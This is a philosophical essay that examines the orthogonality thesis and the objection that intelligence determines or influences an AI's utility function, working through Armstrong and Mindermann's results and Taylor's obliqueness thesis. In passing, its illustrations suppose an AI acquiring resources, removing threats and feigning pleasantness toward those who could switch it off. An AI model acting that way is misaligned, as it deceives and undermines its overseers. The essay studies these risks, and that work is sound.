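# The orthogonality thesis and the claim that intelligence determines the utility function

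## The orthogonality thesis and the objection to it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any ultimate goal, however strange or trivial. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and here it means that an agent's position on one axis does not determine its position on the other.

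Bostrom was arguing against many people's expectation that a machine much cleverer than any human would also be wise, and would drop a stupid goal once it saw how stupid the goal was. He warned against assuming that such a machine would share the benevolence, curiosity or taste for refined culture that people associate with developed minds. The thesis has since become a common premise in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. It has also drawn the persistent objection that becoming smarter changes what an agent wants.

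### Intelligence and final goals

By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", which doesn't include choosing worthwhile ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man could still plan his Tuesdays with perfect foresight and so be intelligent by Bostrom's definition.

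Other writers in the field use similarly thin definitions. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thinks "efficiency" would be a better word. Some people wouldn't call a mind intelligent if it were devoted to something pointless, but we can't predict what machines will do from that usage. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on the technical explanation website Arbital, that a machine able to build structures around stars would be just as powerful if we refused to call it intelligent.

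A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else, as when someone saves money in order to travel. The thesis covers only final goals. Bostrom expects instrumental goals to change all the time as an agent learns. He also expects agents with very different final goals to seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival, a pattern he calls instrumental convergence. A critic of the thesis therefore has to show that final goals change as agents become more intelligent, not just that more intelligent agents take up new projects.

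Bostrom illustrates the thesis with deliberately silly examples. He writes that one can conceive of an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to maximize the number of paperclips that will ever exist. The paperclip maximizer, now the stock example, bends wire when it has little intelligence, but as it becomes more intelligent it studies metallurgy, secures supplies of energy and behaves pleasantly towards anyone who could switch it off. With enough intelligence, it may treat human beings as raw material or as obstacles. It does all this without hating anyone or getting a fact wrong. Bostrom thinks that the sand-grain counter would also often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats, although it looks harmless by comparison. He adds that such simple goals would be easier to build into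 a machine than anything like human values.

Both machines are test cases for a claim about what is possible, not forecasts, and Bostrom qualifies that claim with "more or less". A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong also excludes any goal so complex that describing it would take five planets' worth of material. How much these exceptions weaken the thesis depends on which version one defends. The weak version is only that unusual combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while the strong version is that creating an agent with such a combination is no harder than pursuing its goal.

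### The picture behind the thesis

A utility function scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. A policy gives the agent's action in each situation. In the textbook picture, a rational agent predicts how likely each outcome is under each policy, scores the outcomes with its utility function, and adopts the policy with the highest expected score. The expected score of a policy π is the sum of P(o | π) × U(o) over all outcomes o, where P(o | π) is the probability of outcome o under π and U(o) is its score.

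In this formula, intelligence affects the accuracy of the probabilities and the search for good policies, but not U. If U assigns one point per paperclip, a less intelligent agent might consider only bending wire by hand, and expect to make a thousand clips. A more intelligent agent might notice that it could spend the first year designing a machine, with an even chance of making a million clips or none. That plan has an expected score of 500,000, so the agent studies engineering instead of bending wire. The two agents behave very differently but have the same utility function. If U instead assigned one point per grain of sand counted, the same powers of prediction and search would produce an agent that counts sand.

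Armstrong regards the thesis as trivially true for an AI whose utility function is a separate part of its program, because a programmer could replace that function with another. The theory of rational choice doesn't restrict the utility function either. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats expected utility maximization as an assumption about how an agent pursues its ends, compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

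But many agents are not divided into a utility function and a separate intelligence. Armstrong gives neural networks and humans as examples. The utility function of such an agent may be only an observer's summary of what the agent seems to prefer, in which case it is not a component that someone could replace. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a critical essay, identifies the clean separation of goals from "core intelligence" as a common assumption about advanced AI. Most of the dispute is about agents for which that assumption is in doubt.

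### Hume on belief and desire

The thesis has a precursor in the work of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. The belief that it is sunny outside, for example, sends a person outdoors only if that person would like some sun. Hume therefore rejects the familiar story in which reason and passion fight for control of a person and virtue consists in letting reason win.

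*A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008), a modern defence of the Humean theory of motivation, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that action always requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The second is that reasoning can change desires only if a desire is already among its premises.

If Hume is right, an agent can form new beliefs, about what is good for instance, and still want exactly what it wanted before. A defender of orthogonality can use this to answer the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at certain beliefs and that those beliefs would then move it to act.

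Bostrom accepts this support but doesn't rely on it. He argues that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override those beliefs, great intelligence might not bring those particular beliefs with it, or someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing inside it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Similarly, he argues that even if there are objective moral reasons, an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them fully. The reply about overriding desires seems the strongest, because it grants that the agent has the belief and is motivated by it. The critic would then have to show that no desire could outweigh that motivation.

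Hume's theory, though, rules out only one way for intelligence to produce new desires, which is through beliefs and reasoning. An agent's desires might also change because the concepts it frames them in have changed, or they might differ from another agent's because the process that made it intelligent also gave it different desires. Sinhababu's second claim covers desires that change as the conclusion of reasoning, and neither case has to involve such a change.

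### The objection in premises

Recent critics have mostly taken those other roads. Put together, their argument runs as follows.

1. What an agent wants depends on its concepts, on its reasoning and on the process that made it.
2. These change with the agent's intelligence.
3. So intelligence shapes the utility function.
4. So goals and intelligence are not independent.

Jessica Taylor makes the argument from concepts in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. The things a utility function scores come from the agent's ontology, the set of concepts the agent uses to describe the world. More intelligent agents tend to replace their ontology with a more realistic one, as humans did when they learned physics. Taylor concludes that intelligence and the utility function vary together through the ontology. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, an essay from 2026, gives the blunter example of a worm with 302 neurons,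 which avoids heat and cold but cannot want a job because it has no concept of one. The example is a weak objection to Bostrom, since he had already allowed that very unintelligent systems may be unable to hold complex goals.

The same essay argues, more ambitiously, that evolution or the training of an AI selects an agent's model of the world and its goals together, because both contribute to whatever the process rewards. Heylighen (2026) makes a similar argument about living things in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A bitter taste is both an evaluation, which makes an animal spit out a berry, and an implicit prediction that the berry may be poisonous. In his view, knowledge and values evolved together to aid survival, and a theory that puts them on separate axes misdescribes every organism that has ever lived.

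Heylighen also argues from computation that a mind with one rigid goal and no other values to filter its options would face more possibilities than it could examine. No agent can examine every course of action open to it. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences of play, more than there are particles in the universe. An agent therefore needs something to select which options are worth considering, and Heylighen argues that values do this.

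This shows that an intelligent agent needs priorities, but not that those priorities have to be final goals. A paperclip maximizer could attend to metallurgy and ignore poetry only because metallurgy helps it make paperclips. Arbital similarly argues that an agent without scientific curiosity can do good science, as long as it understands why the results will be useful. Heylighen would say that working out what is useful is itself the hopeless search. But agents can shorten that search with habits and rules of thumb learned from experience, and it is hard to see why these could never help an agent make paperclips.

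The step to the third premise is also imprecise. If a single training process produces both an agent's skill and its goals, the two may be correlated without either affecting the other, in which case "shapes" is the wrong word.

The larger problem is that the third premise covers two claims, one much stronger than the other. The determination claim is that an agent's level of intelligence fixes its utility function, and not only its policy, so two equally intelligent agents must want the same things. The weaker influence claim is that intelligence shifts the utility function without fixing it, which still allows equally intelligent agents to want different things.

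The claim that intelligence determines the utility function would, if true, refute Bostrom's thesis, because it allows only one goal at each level of intelligence and he allows almost any. But the arguments from concepts and from origins do not establish the claim. Learning physics, for example, changed the concepts of everyone who learned it, but physicists still disagree about what is worth wanting.

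The influence claim has much better support, but whether it yields the conclusion depends on what "independent" means. Height and weight are not statistically independent, since taller people tend to weigh more, but some tall people weigh very little. Similarly, more intelligent agents might tend towards certain goals even if almost every combination of intelligence and goal is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes some of the confusion to the name, which readers easily take to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong explicitly limits his thesis to which agents can exist and makes no claim about how goals and intelligence change over time. An agent whose goals drift as it learns is therefore not a counterexample, provided that another equally intelligent agent could have the goal the first one lost.

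Taylor argues mainly against the strong version of the thesis. She expects intelligence to influence values without making them all converge on one point. That influence can still be strong, and she roughly guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, whereas Bostrom's picture would make it 90. She admits, though, that she cannot say exactly what question she is answering with this number.

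### Why the answer matters

Aligning an AI means making sure it has the goals its makers or users would want it to have. This would be unnecessary for a highly intelligent AI if high intelligence guaranteed good goals, and impossible if it guaranteed bad ones. In the first case, the safest course might be to make the AI as intelligent as possible. Yudkowsky values the orthogonality thesis because it rules out both cases. It implies that people could build a benevolent AI, but also that they could fail and build one that never decides to be benevolent on its own. Everitt and colleagues conclude that designers must put beneficial goals in, since these will not emerge by themselves as a system gets smarter. Tarsney lists the thesis among the premises of the argument that very capable AI agents may seek power over humanity. Without it, one might hope that intelligence itself would make them averse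 to power.

People who hope that the thesis is false usually imagine it failing in a benign way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital page that most of the plausible ways it could fail would be bad news. If there are goals that a powerful mind cannot hold, he thinks they are more likely to include human values than making paperclips. For example, he has suggested that training may reliably instil only goals about an AI's own sensory data, which would exclude most of what people care about. He gives this possibility significant probability, though it is not his leading hypothesis.

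The influence claim would have practical consequences even if every version of the determination claim were false. Designers could still choose a goal for an AI, but they could not count on it surviving large gains in the system's intelligence. Taylor goes further, concluding that aligning a superintelligence with today's human values is probably impossible, partly because nobody has found a satisfactory way to translate a goal from old concepts into new ones.

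## Utility function, planner and policy

The determination claim and the influence claim both concern what happens to an agent's utility function as the agent becomes more intelligent. Testing either claim requires distinguishing a change in what the agent wants from a change in how well it pursues what it wants. This is hard to do from behaviour alone, because either change can produce the same new behaviour.

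### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem into mathematical form. They had people in mind, whose preferences an AI might try to work out by watching them, but the formalism fits any agent. A reward function R gives a score to each action in each state of the world. Adding up the scores along a whole course of events gives that course a utility, so a reward function is roughly a utility function cut into steps. A policy π names one action for every state. The planner p connects the two, by taking in a reward function and putting out a policy:

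π = p(R)

The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A perfect planner returns the policy that collects the most reward, while a short-sighted one optimizes only for the next step. The definition also allows a planner that always picks the worst action. A planner and a reward function are "compatible" with a policy if the planner turns the reward function into the policy.

Let c be capability, meaning intelligence in Bostrom's sense, and let p<sub>c</sub> be a planner with capability c. This notation is slightly simplified, since two equally capable planners can have different biases. The positions in the dispute are then as follows.

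- Orthogonality: π = p<sub>c</sub>(R), with R free. Almost any reward function can go with any level of capability.
- Determination: R = g(c), for some rule g. An agent with capability c can have only one reward function.
- Influence: R = g(c, x), where x is the agent's starting point and history. Capability affects the reward function, but so does x.

These formulas show how influence and orthogonality can both be true. Suppose that an agent's reward for each paperclip is x + c, where x is a number it started with and c is its level of intelligence. Every agent then values paperclips more as it gets smarter. But for any level c and any number k, some possible agent values paperclips at exactly k, namely the one that started with x = k − c.

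### The fork and the workshop

Imagine an agent at a fork in a path. If it goes left, it gets one paperclip and one staple, and the task ends. If it goes right, it gets nothing at first but reaches a workshop, where it can take either three paperclips or three staples.

Suppose the agent wants only paperclips and scores one point for each. Its rewards are 1 for going left, 0 for going right, 3 for taking the paperclips in the workshop and 0 for taking the staples. A planner that looks one step ahead compares 1 with 0 and goes left. A far-sighted planner compares 1 with 0 + 3, so it goes right and takes the paperclips. The two agents have the same reward function but different capabilities, as a defender of orthogonality would expect.

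Suppose an agent used to go left and, after an upgrade, goes right and takes the paperclips. The upgrade might have improved the agent's planning, or it might have left the planning alone and made the agent prefer the right-hand path. Either explanation fits everything the agent does, because a one-step planner would act just like the far-sighted agent if its rewards were 1 for left, 2 for right, 3 for the paperclips and 0 for the staples. At the fork it would compare 1 with 2 and go right, and in the workshop it would compare 3 with 0 and take the paperclips.

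The same trick works for other far-sighted agents. If a one-step planner's immediate reward for each action is the total reward that the far-sighted agent can expect after that action, the planner will choose the same actions as the agent.

*AGI will have learnt utility functions*, an essay on how advanced AI might come to have goals, points out that the aim in chess and Go is known and fixed, which is to win. But a program that searches ahead also has to score the unfinished positions it reaches. The chess computer Deep Blue did this with hand-written rules about pieces and position, and the Go program AlphaGo used a neural network's learned estimate. A better estimate can change how a program plays so much that its goal seems to have changed, even though its aim is still to win.

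In the fork example, we can distinguish the two explanations by removing the paperclips from the workshop, leaving the staples, and making sure the agent knows. For the far-sighted agent that wants paperclips, going right is now worth 0, so it goes left. The one-step agent that likes the right-hand path still scores 2 for going right, so it still goes right.

The test works because only two explanations were considered. If the agent goes left, it could also be a one-step planner whose reward for going right is 2 when the workshop has paperclips and 0 when it has none. If the agent goes right, it could be a far-sighted planner that also likes the right-hand path, which would mean the upgrade changed both its planning and its values. The table compares these agents. All of them take the paperclips if they are in the stocked workshop, and going left is always worth 1.

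| Planner | Rewards | Value of right, with paperclips | Choice | Value of right, without paperclips | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Paperclips only | 0 | Left | 0 | Left |
| Far-sighted | Paperclips only | 3 | Right | 0 | Left |
| One-step | Likes going right | 2 | Right | 2 | Right |
| Far-sighted | Likes going right | 5 | Right | 2 | Right |
| One-step | Likes going right if there are paperclips | 2 | Right | 0 | Left |

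### Any reward function fits any policy

More tests would rule out more explanations, but they could never rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem.

An agent that goes right and takes the paperclips might therefore care only about staples but have a planner that makes it do this anyway. This sounds absurd only because people assume that agents have some competence at getting what they want. Without that assumption, behaviour places no restriction on R.

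Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for instance, is harmless because it does not change an agent's choices. Two reward functions may also recommend the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, but an observer who knows that the agent is perfectly rational can tell them apart by watching it in enough environments. More watching does not help when the agent's rationality is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, so their theorem holds even when the observer has the results of every possible test. They see it as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions.

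The ambiguity can be a problem for anyone who wants to act on someone else's behalf. Suppose a helper does not know whether a person's reward function is R or its opposite, −R. The helper's regret is the best score it could have got minus the score it did get. Its regret under R and its regret under −R always add up to the gap between the best and worst possible scores under R, because every point it loses on one measure it gains on the other. So at least one of the two regrets is half the gap or more. In the workshop, where the paperclips are worth 3 or −3 and the staples 0, a helper that tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected regret of 1.5 either way. If it takes the paperclips, it risks a regret of 3. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this bound, which covers every policy a helper could follow.

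### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists constantly face several theories that fit the same data, and often prefer the simplest. One might hope to dismiss the staple-lover with the paperclip habit on the same grounds. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this fails. They start with three explanations, which they call degenerate pairs, that someone can construct for any policy. For the policy of going right and taking the paperclips, they are:

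- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything. The agent wants nothing, and goes right and takes the paperclips anyway.
- A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- An anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The agent hates everything it does and always acts against its own wishes.

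They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function reproduces the policy, so no pair can have a much shorter program than the policy has. Given a program for the policy, a few extra lines produce any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions. All three degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

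The explanation of a human's behaviour that most people would accept is probably much longer. It has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates what those people wanted from their mistake has to quantify each effect. It also has to specify what counts as a mistake. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and participants in one study changed their minds about which of their own choices was rational. The policy contains none of this information, so including it makes the explanation longer.

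Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture, and some short theory of human psychology might produce the sensible explanation after all. Even then, simplicity could hardly distinguish that explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite of what we think and always fails to get it. This second explanation negates both the planner and the reward function, so it fits the same behaviour and takes almost no extra code.

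Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains if the measure also counts a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, as some people suggested to them, would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which whichever explanation one favours has the code "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as negation and running a planner on a reward function, have short programs.

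In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which implies that every decision anyone has ever made was the best one possible. This is the greedy pair, and anyone who adopted it would have to count every change in an agent's behaviour as a change in its values. The indifferent pair is about as simple, but under it no change in behaviour would ever count as a change in values. A preference for simple explanations therefore isn't enough to tell whether intelligence changes what agents want.

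People do judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. Suppose an AI shows someone manipulative adverts and the person then buys the product. The person may still be rational and now want the product, or their wishes may be unchanged and the adverts may have stopped them from acting on those wishes. Both explanations predict the purchase. If the AI had used coercive brain surgery instead, most people would readily choose the second explanation, but they would be relying on a normative assumption to do so.

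### Looking inside the agent

Another source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with an unlikely hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

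Alice's action doesn't settle which utility function she has, but her reasoning might. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls because it is below one half, she is trying to lose. This inference works only if we have correctly identified the quantities in her head. A variable in a computer program may be named "chance of winning" but represent something else, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

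In his earlier defence of orthogonality, Armstrong calls a utility function prescriptive if it is a component of the agent, and descriptive if it is only an observer's summary of the agent's preferences. Two observers can summarize the same behaviour differently and both be right, which isn't possible when they disagree about what a component of a program computes.

*AGI will have learnt utility functions* describes the purest form of an agent with a prescriptive utility function. The agent reads its sensors, updates its estimate of the state of the world, and generates a set of plans. It then simulates where each plan would lead, scores the results with its utility function, and carries out the best plan. The planner and the utility function are separate modules, so one could test the influence claim by letting the agent simulate a thousand times as many plans and checking whether the utility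 function had changed. The utility function would stay the same unless something rewrote it.

According to the essay, probably no one could build such an agent for a complicated goal in the real world. If the utility function scored what the agent's cameras saw, a paperclip maximizer would spend its time staring at paperclips, and would lose points whenever it looked away to make more. The essay predicts that designers will instead train a utility function on examples, in which case the agent's later experiences could also change it. Such a function would still be prescriptive, because the agent would consult it to choose, but it would depend on the agent's history and perhaps on its capability. So even when a utility function is a definite part of an agent, it may change as the agent becomes more intelligent.

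### A utility function for every policy

Critics of orthogonality who want to cover all agents may be tempted by the descriptive reading, since every agent has a descriptive utility function. In fact, it has one that it maximizes perfectly. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives the construction. Let h be a history, meaning everything that has happened to the agent so far, and let a be an action. Then define U(h, a) as 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and as 0 otherwise. The agent scores a point at every step, and any other policy scores fewer. (All histories must have the same number of steps, since otherwise an agent might gain by breaking its policy once in order to reach a longer history.)

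This is almost the same as the reward function in the greedy pair, except that it applies to whole histories. It works for anything that behaves in any way. The example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* is a creature that twitches on the ground, and so maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Shah was arguing against the claim that a highly intelligent AI must pursue goals in a dangerous way because it must maximize some utility function. A rock also maximizes some utility function in this sense. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is sound but says he missed an important connection between coherent preferences and goals.

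If a utility function can be any summary that fits an agent's choices, the determination claim becomes almost trivial. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, for any rule that assigns a reward function to each level of capability, every agent has some planner that turns its assigned reward function into what the agent actually does. This holds even if the rule is that all agents of human intelligence want staples and all agents above that level want silence. So any collection of agents can be described as one in which capability fixes the reward function. The easiest way is to give every agent a reward of zero and put all the differences into the planners. An opponent could, with equal justification, describe the same agents as each having a different reward function.

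The claim is only *almost* trivial because the planner is supposed to have capability c. A planner that ignores its reward function has no skill at pursuing that reward, so it would be odd to call it highly capable. Shah's construction, by contrast, makes every agent perfectly successful by its own standards, so the twitching creature is as good at getting what it wants as any superintelligence. Capability is then the same for every agent, so the reward function cannot vary with it.

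The influence claim also becomes trivial. The short-sighted and far-sighted agents at the fork both wanted paperclips, but Shah's method gives one of them a point for going left and the other a point for going right. Any improvement in an agent's intelligence that alters even one of its choices would count as a change in its utility function, even if the improvement only corrected its arithmetic. This is true on this definition, but it is not an objection to Bostrom, who never doubted that smarter agents act differently.

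A critic therefore needs either a prescriptive utility function or a descriptive one with some restriction on it. Armstrong uses an informal restriction. He counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream among its goals. The paperclip-seeking agent at the fork passes this test because it gets as many paperclips as it can whether or not the workshop has any. The agent that likes the right-hand path does not, since it walks past a paperclip to reach a workshop full of staples.

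By the same standard, the one-step agent that goes right only when there are paperclips in the workshop also wants paperclips. That seems correct, because if an agent's scores always rise and fall with the number of paperclips it can get, it hardly matters whether an observer attributes those scores to planning or to values. Armstrong's standard is a normative assumption, and a rather vague one, but it gives the influence claim some content. A critic who adopts it has to show that more intelligent agents steer towards different outcomes, not just that they take different routes to the same ones.

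### Trading beliefs against values

Jessica Taylor bases one of her arguments against strong orthogonality on a similar ambiguity, between what an agent believes and what it values. Suppose an agent is unsure which of several possible worlds it is in. It chooses the action a that maximizes the sum of P(w) × U(a, w) over all worlds w, where P(w) is the probability it gives to world w, and U(a, w) is the utility of taking action a in that world. Now choose any positive factor f(w) for each world. Multiply the probability of each world by its factor, and divide the utilities in that world by the same factor:

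P′(w) = P(w) × f(w) / Z  
U′(a, w) = U(a, w) / f(w)

Here Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The factors cancel when P′ is multiplied by U′, so the expected utility of every action is its old value divided by Z. Since Z is the same for all actions, the best action is still the best. In Taylor's example, the factor is 2 in worlds where some chosen statement is true and 1 everywhere else.

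At the fork, suppose that the agent wants paperclips and thinks the workshop is equally likely to be stocked or empty. Going left is worth 1 and going right is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, so it goes right. Now suppose that the weight on the stocked world is doubled, so that the probabilities become 2/3 for stocked and 1/3 for empty, and that each paperclip is worth only half a point if the workshop is stocked. Going right is worth 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, and going left is worth 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. The agent still goes right, and the ratio between the two values is still 3 to 2, because the agent's greater confidence that the workshop is stocked is offset by the lower value it places on paperclips in that case.

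*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives a more natural example, with two donors called April and Autumn. April comes to think that AI alignment research has a 10% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn puts the chance at 0.001%, but new moral arguments have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both expected values equal a billion lives saved, so April and Autumn make the same funding decisions. An observer couldn't tell from their donations that April has changed her beliefs and Autumn her values.

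Taylor argues from this that strong orthogonality is unlikely to be true of values. Intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so strong orthogonality is unlikely to be true of beliefs. The same applies to values because the two are interchangeable, in the sense that one can shift content from one to the other without changing any choice.

The premise is right, but in Taylor's setup the utility function scores outcomes, so the reweighted function can exist only if the outcome includes everything that the factor depends on. An agent that goes left ends up with one paperclip whether or not the workshop was stocked. After the reweighting, that paperclip is worth half a point in one case and a full point in the other, although the agent never went near the workshop. This reweighting is therefore impossible if the utility function must depend only on the number of paperclips.

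The conclusion doesn't follow, because beliefs and values respond differently to evidence, although they may be interchangeable at any given moment. Suppose the agent at the fork learns that the workshop is stocked. On the original description, going right is now worth 3 and going left is worth 1. On the reweighted description, they are worth 1.5 and 0.5. The two descriptions still agree about what the agent will do, and in both of them the agent's beliefs have changed while its utility function has stayed the same. This holds for any reweighting factors and any evidence about which world the agent is in. An observer will find a change in values only by switching descriptions halfway through.

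Taylor also mentions an extreme case in which all agents have the same utility function and differ only in their beliefs about which actions produce utility. An agent that makes paperclips and one that makes staples would then both want utility but disagree about which product yields it. This would make the determination claim true of all agents. But no amount of evidence about paperclips, staples and the rest of the world would resolve the disagreement, so these "beliefs" are really values.

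Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments. She expects the reply that some of an agent's beliefs change as it thinks, while its values, and perhaps some other beliefs, do not. She doubts that real agents separate so neatly into parts that change and parts that don't. An agent with limited computing power, for example, changes its mind about mathematics without new evidence about the world, and it might revise its judgements about what is valuable in much the same way. Her doubt is reasonable, but it is a separate claim about how limited minds work, and the interchange of beliefs and values does not support it.

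## What the objection must prove against each version of the thesis

A critic who has settled what counts as a utility function still has to choose which version of the orthogonality thesis to attack. The versions differ greatly in strength, so an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

### The versions

In Bostrom's version, more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal. He explains in a footnote that he means logical possibility. It might still be very hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. Besides the limits on memory and the mind that wants to be stupid, he allows one more exception. An agent may not really "have" a goal unless the goal is integrated with its decision-making, which takes processing power, so storing a treatise on justice in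 a thermostat's memory wouldn't give the thermostat the goal of justice. None of these exceptions rules out a simple goal in a very intelligent mind, which is the case people argue about.

Armstrong goes further and says the thesis is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. A Gödel statement is one that a particular reasoning system cannot prove, so the statement this agent wants to prove changes whenever the agent becomes more intelligent. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as impressing people who want the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes unmanageably complex goals. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any remaining goal. It mentions only high intelligence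 because anyone can make an agent less intelligent. For AIs that humans could build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals very little.

Yudkowsky's weak version covers every tractable goal, meaning roughly any goal that people could work out how to achieve if paid enough. Arbital gives the example of aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of wealth for each paperclip. People would have no special difficulty earning the money, but they could not earn it if the aliens instead wanted the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd. Since making paperclips is tractable, the weak thesis implies that some possible agent makes them because it wants them.

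The strong version adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well as people working for the aliens' money. This would be false if, for example, the agent had to be unable to reflect on itself to keep wanting paperclips, and this made it a worse planner. Yudkowsky also counts any special difficulty in keeping the goal, or in building successors that share it, as evidence against the thesis. *Orthogonality*, in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the slightly weaker claim that pursuing a goal for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it for the sake of something else.

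The last version is the statistical claim that goals and intelligence are statistically independent in the systems people actually build, so that P(goal | intelligence) = P(goal), and knowing how intelligent a system is would not help us predict its goals. Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky do not assert this. The claim is also incomplete until someone specifies the systems, because one training method might produce a correlation that another does not.

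*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, similarly distinguishes "logical" from "empirical" orthogonality. It accepts logical orthogonality, which means that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is among the possible minds. It rejects empirical orthogonality, which means that arbitrary, stupid goals are still a plausible result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. Empirical orthogonality is a weaker claim than zero correlation between intelligence and goals, because it allows that smarter systems might have stupid goals less often, but still often enough to worry about.

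### Diagonality and obliqueness

Taylor contrasts these with two rival theses. The diagonality thesis is that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She formulated it from the writings of the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that goals converge on intelligence for its own sake. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* defends a version of Land's view. Taylor's own obliqueness thesis is that diagonality and strong orthogonality are both false. She thinks values change with intelligence but do not all converge, and agents do not divide cleanly into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed.

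Neither diagonality nor the determination claim implies the other, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose that levels of intelligence are numbered, and that all agents want paperclips at even levels and staples at odd ones. The determination claim is then true because the level fixes the goal, but diagonality is false because the goals never converge. If instead agents of human intelligence have many different goals, which converge only as the agents become vastly more intelligent, then diagonality is true and the determination claim is false. The influence claim is one part of obliqueness, which also denies convergence and makes a claim about how minds are put together.

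Taylor spends little time on diagonality because she expects few readers to accept it. The standard theories of ideal rationality don't fix an agent's utility function or its initial beliefs about matters that no evidence could settle, so nothing in those theories would make all agents converge on one goal.

### Some agent and every agent

The weak thesis says:

- For every tractable goal G and every level of intelligence c, there is **some** possible agent that has goal G and at least intelligence c.

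To deny it is to say:

- For some tractable goal G and some level of intelligence c, **every** possible agent with at least intelligence c lacks goal G.

The critic needs only one such goal, but must show that no possible agent could have it. Examples of agents whose goals changed as they became smarter don't prove this, however many there are. Arbital already grants that some agents may have apparent utility functions that shift as their intelligence increases, and that particular designs may restrict which goals an agent can have.

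Even an influence on every agent would not refute the thesis, because a different starting point might offset it, as with the agents that value each paperclip at x + c. The influence would have to be so strong that no starting point leads to paperclips.

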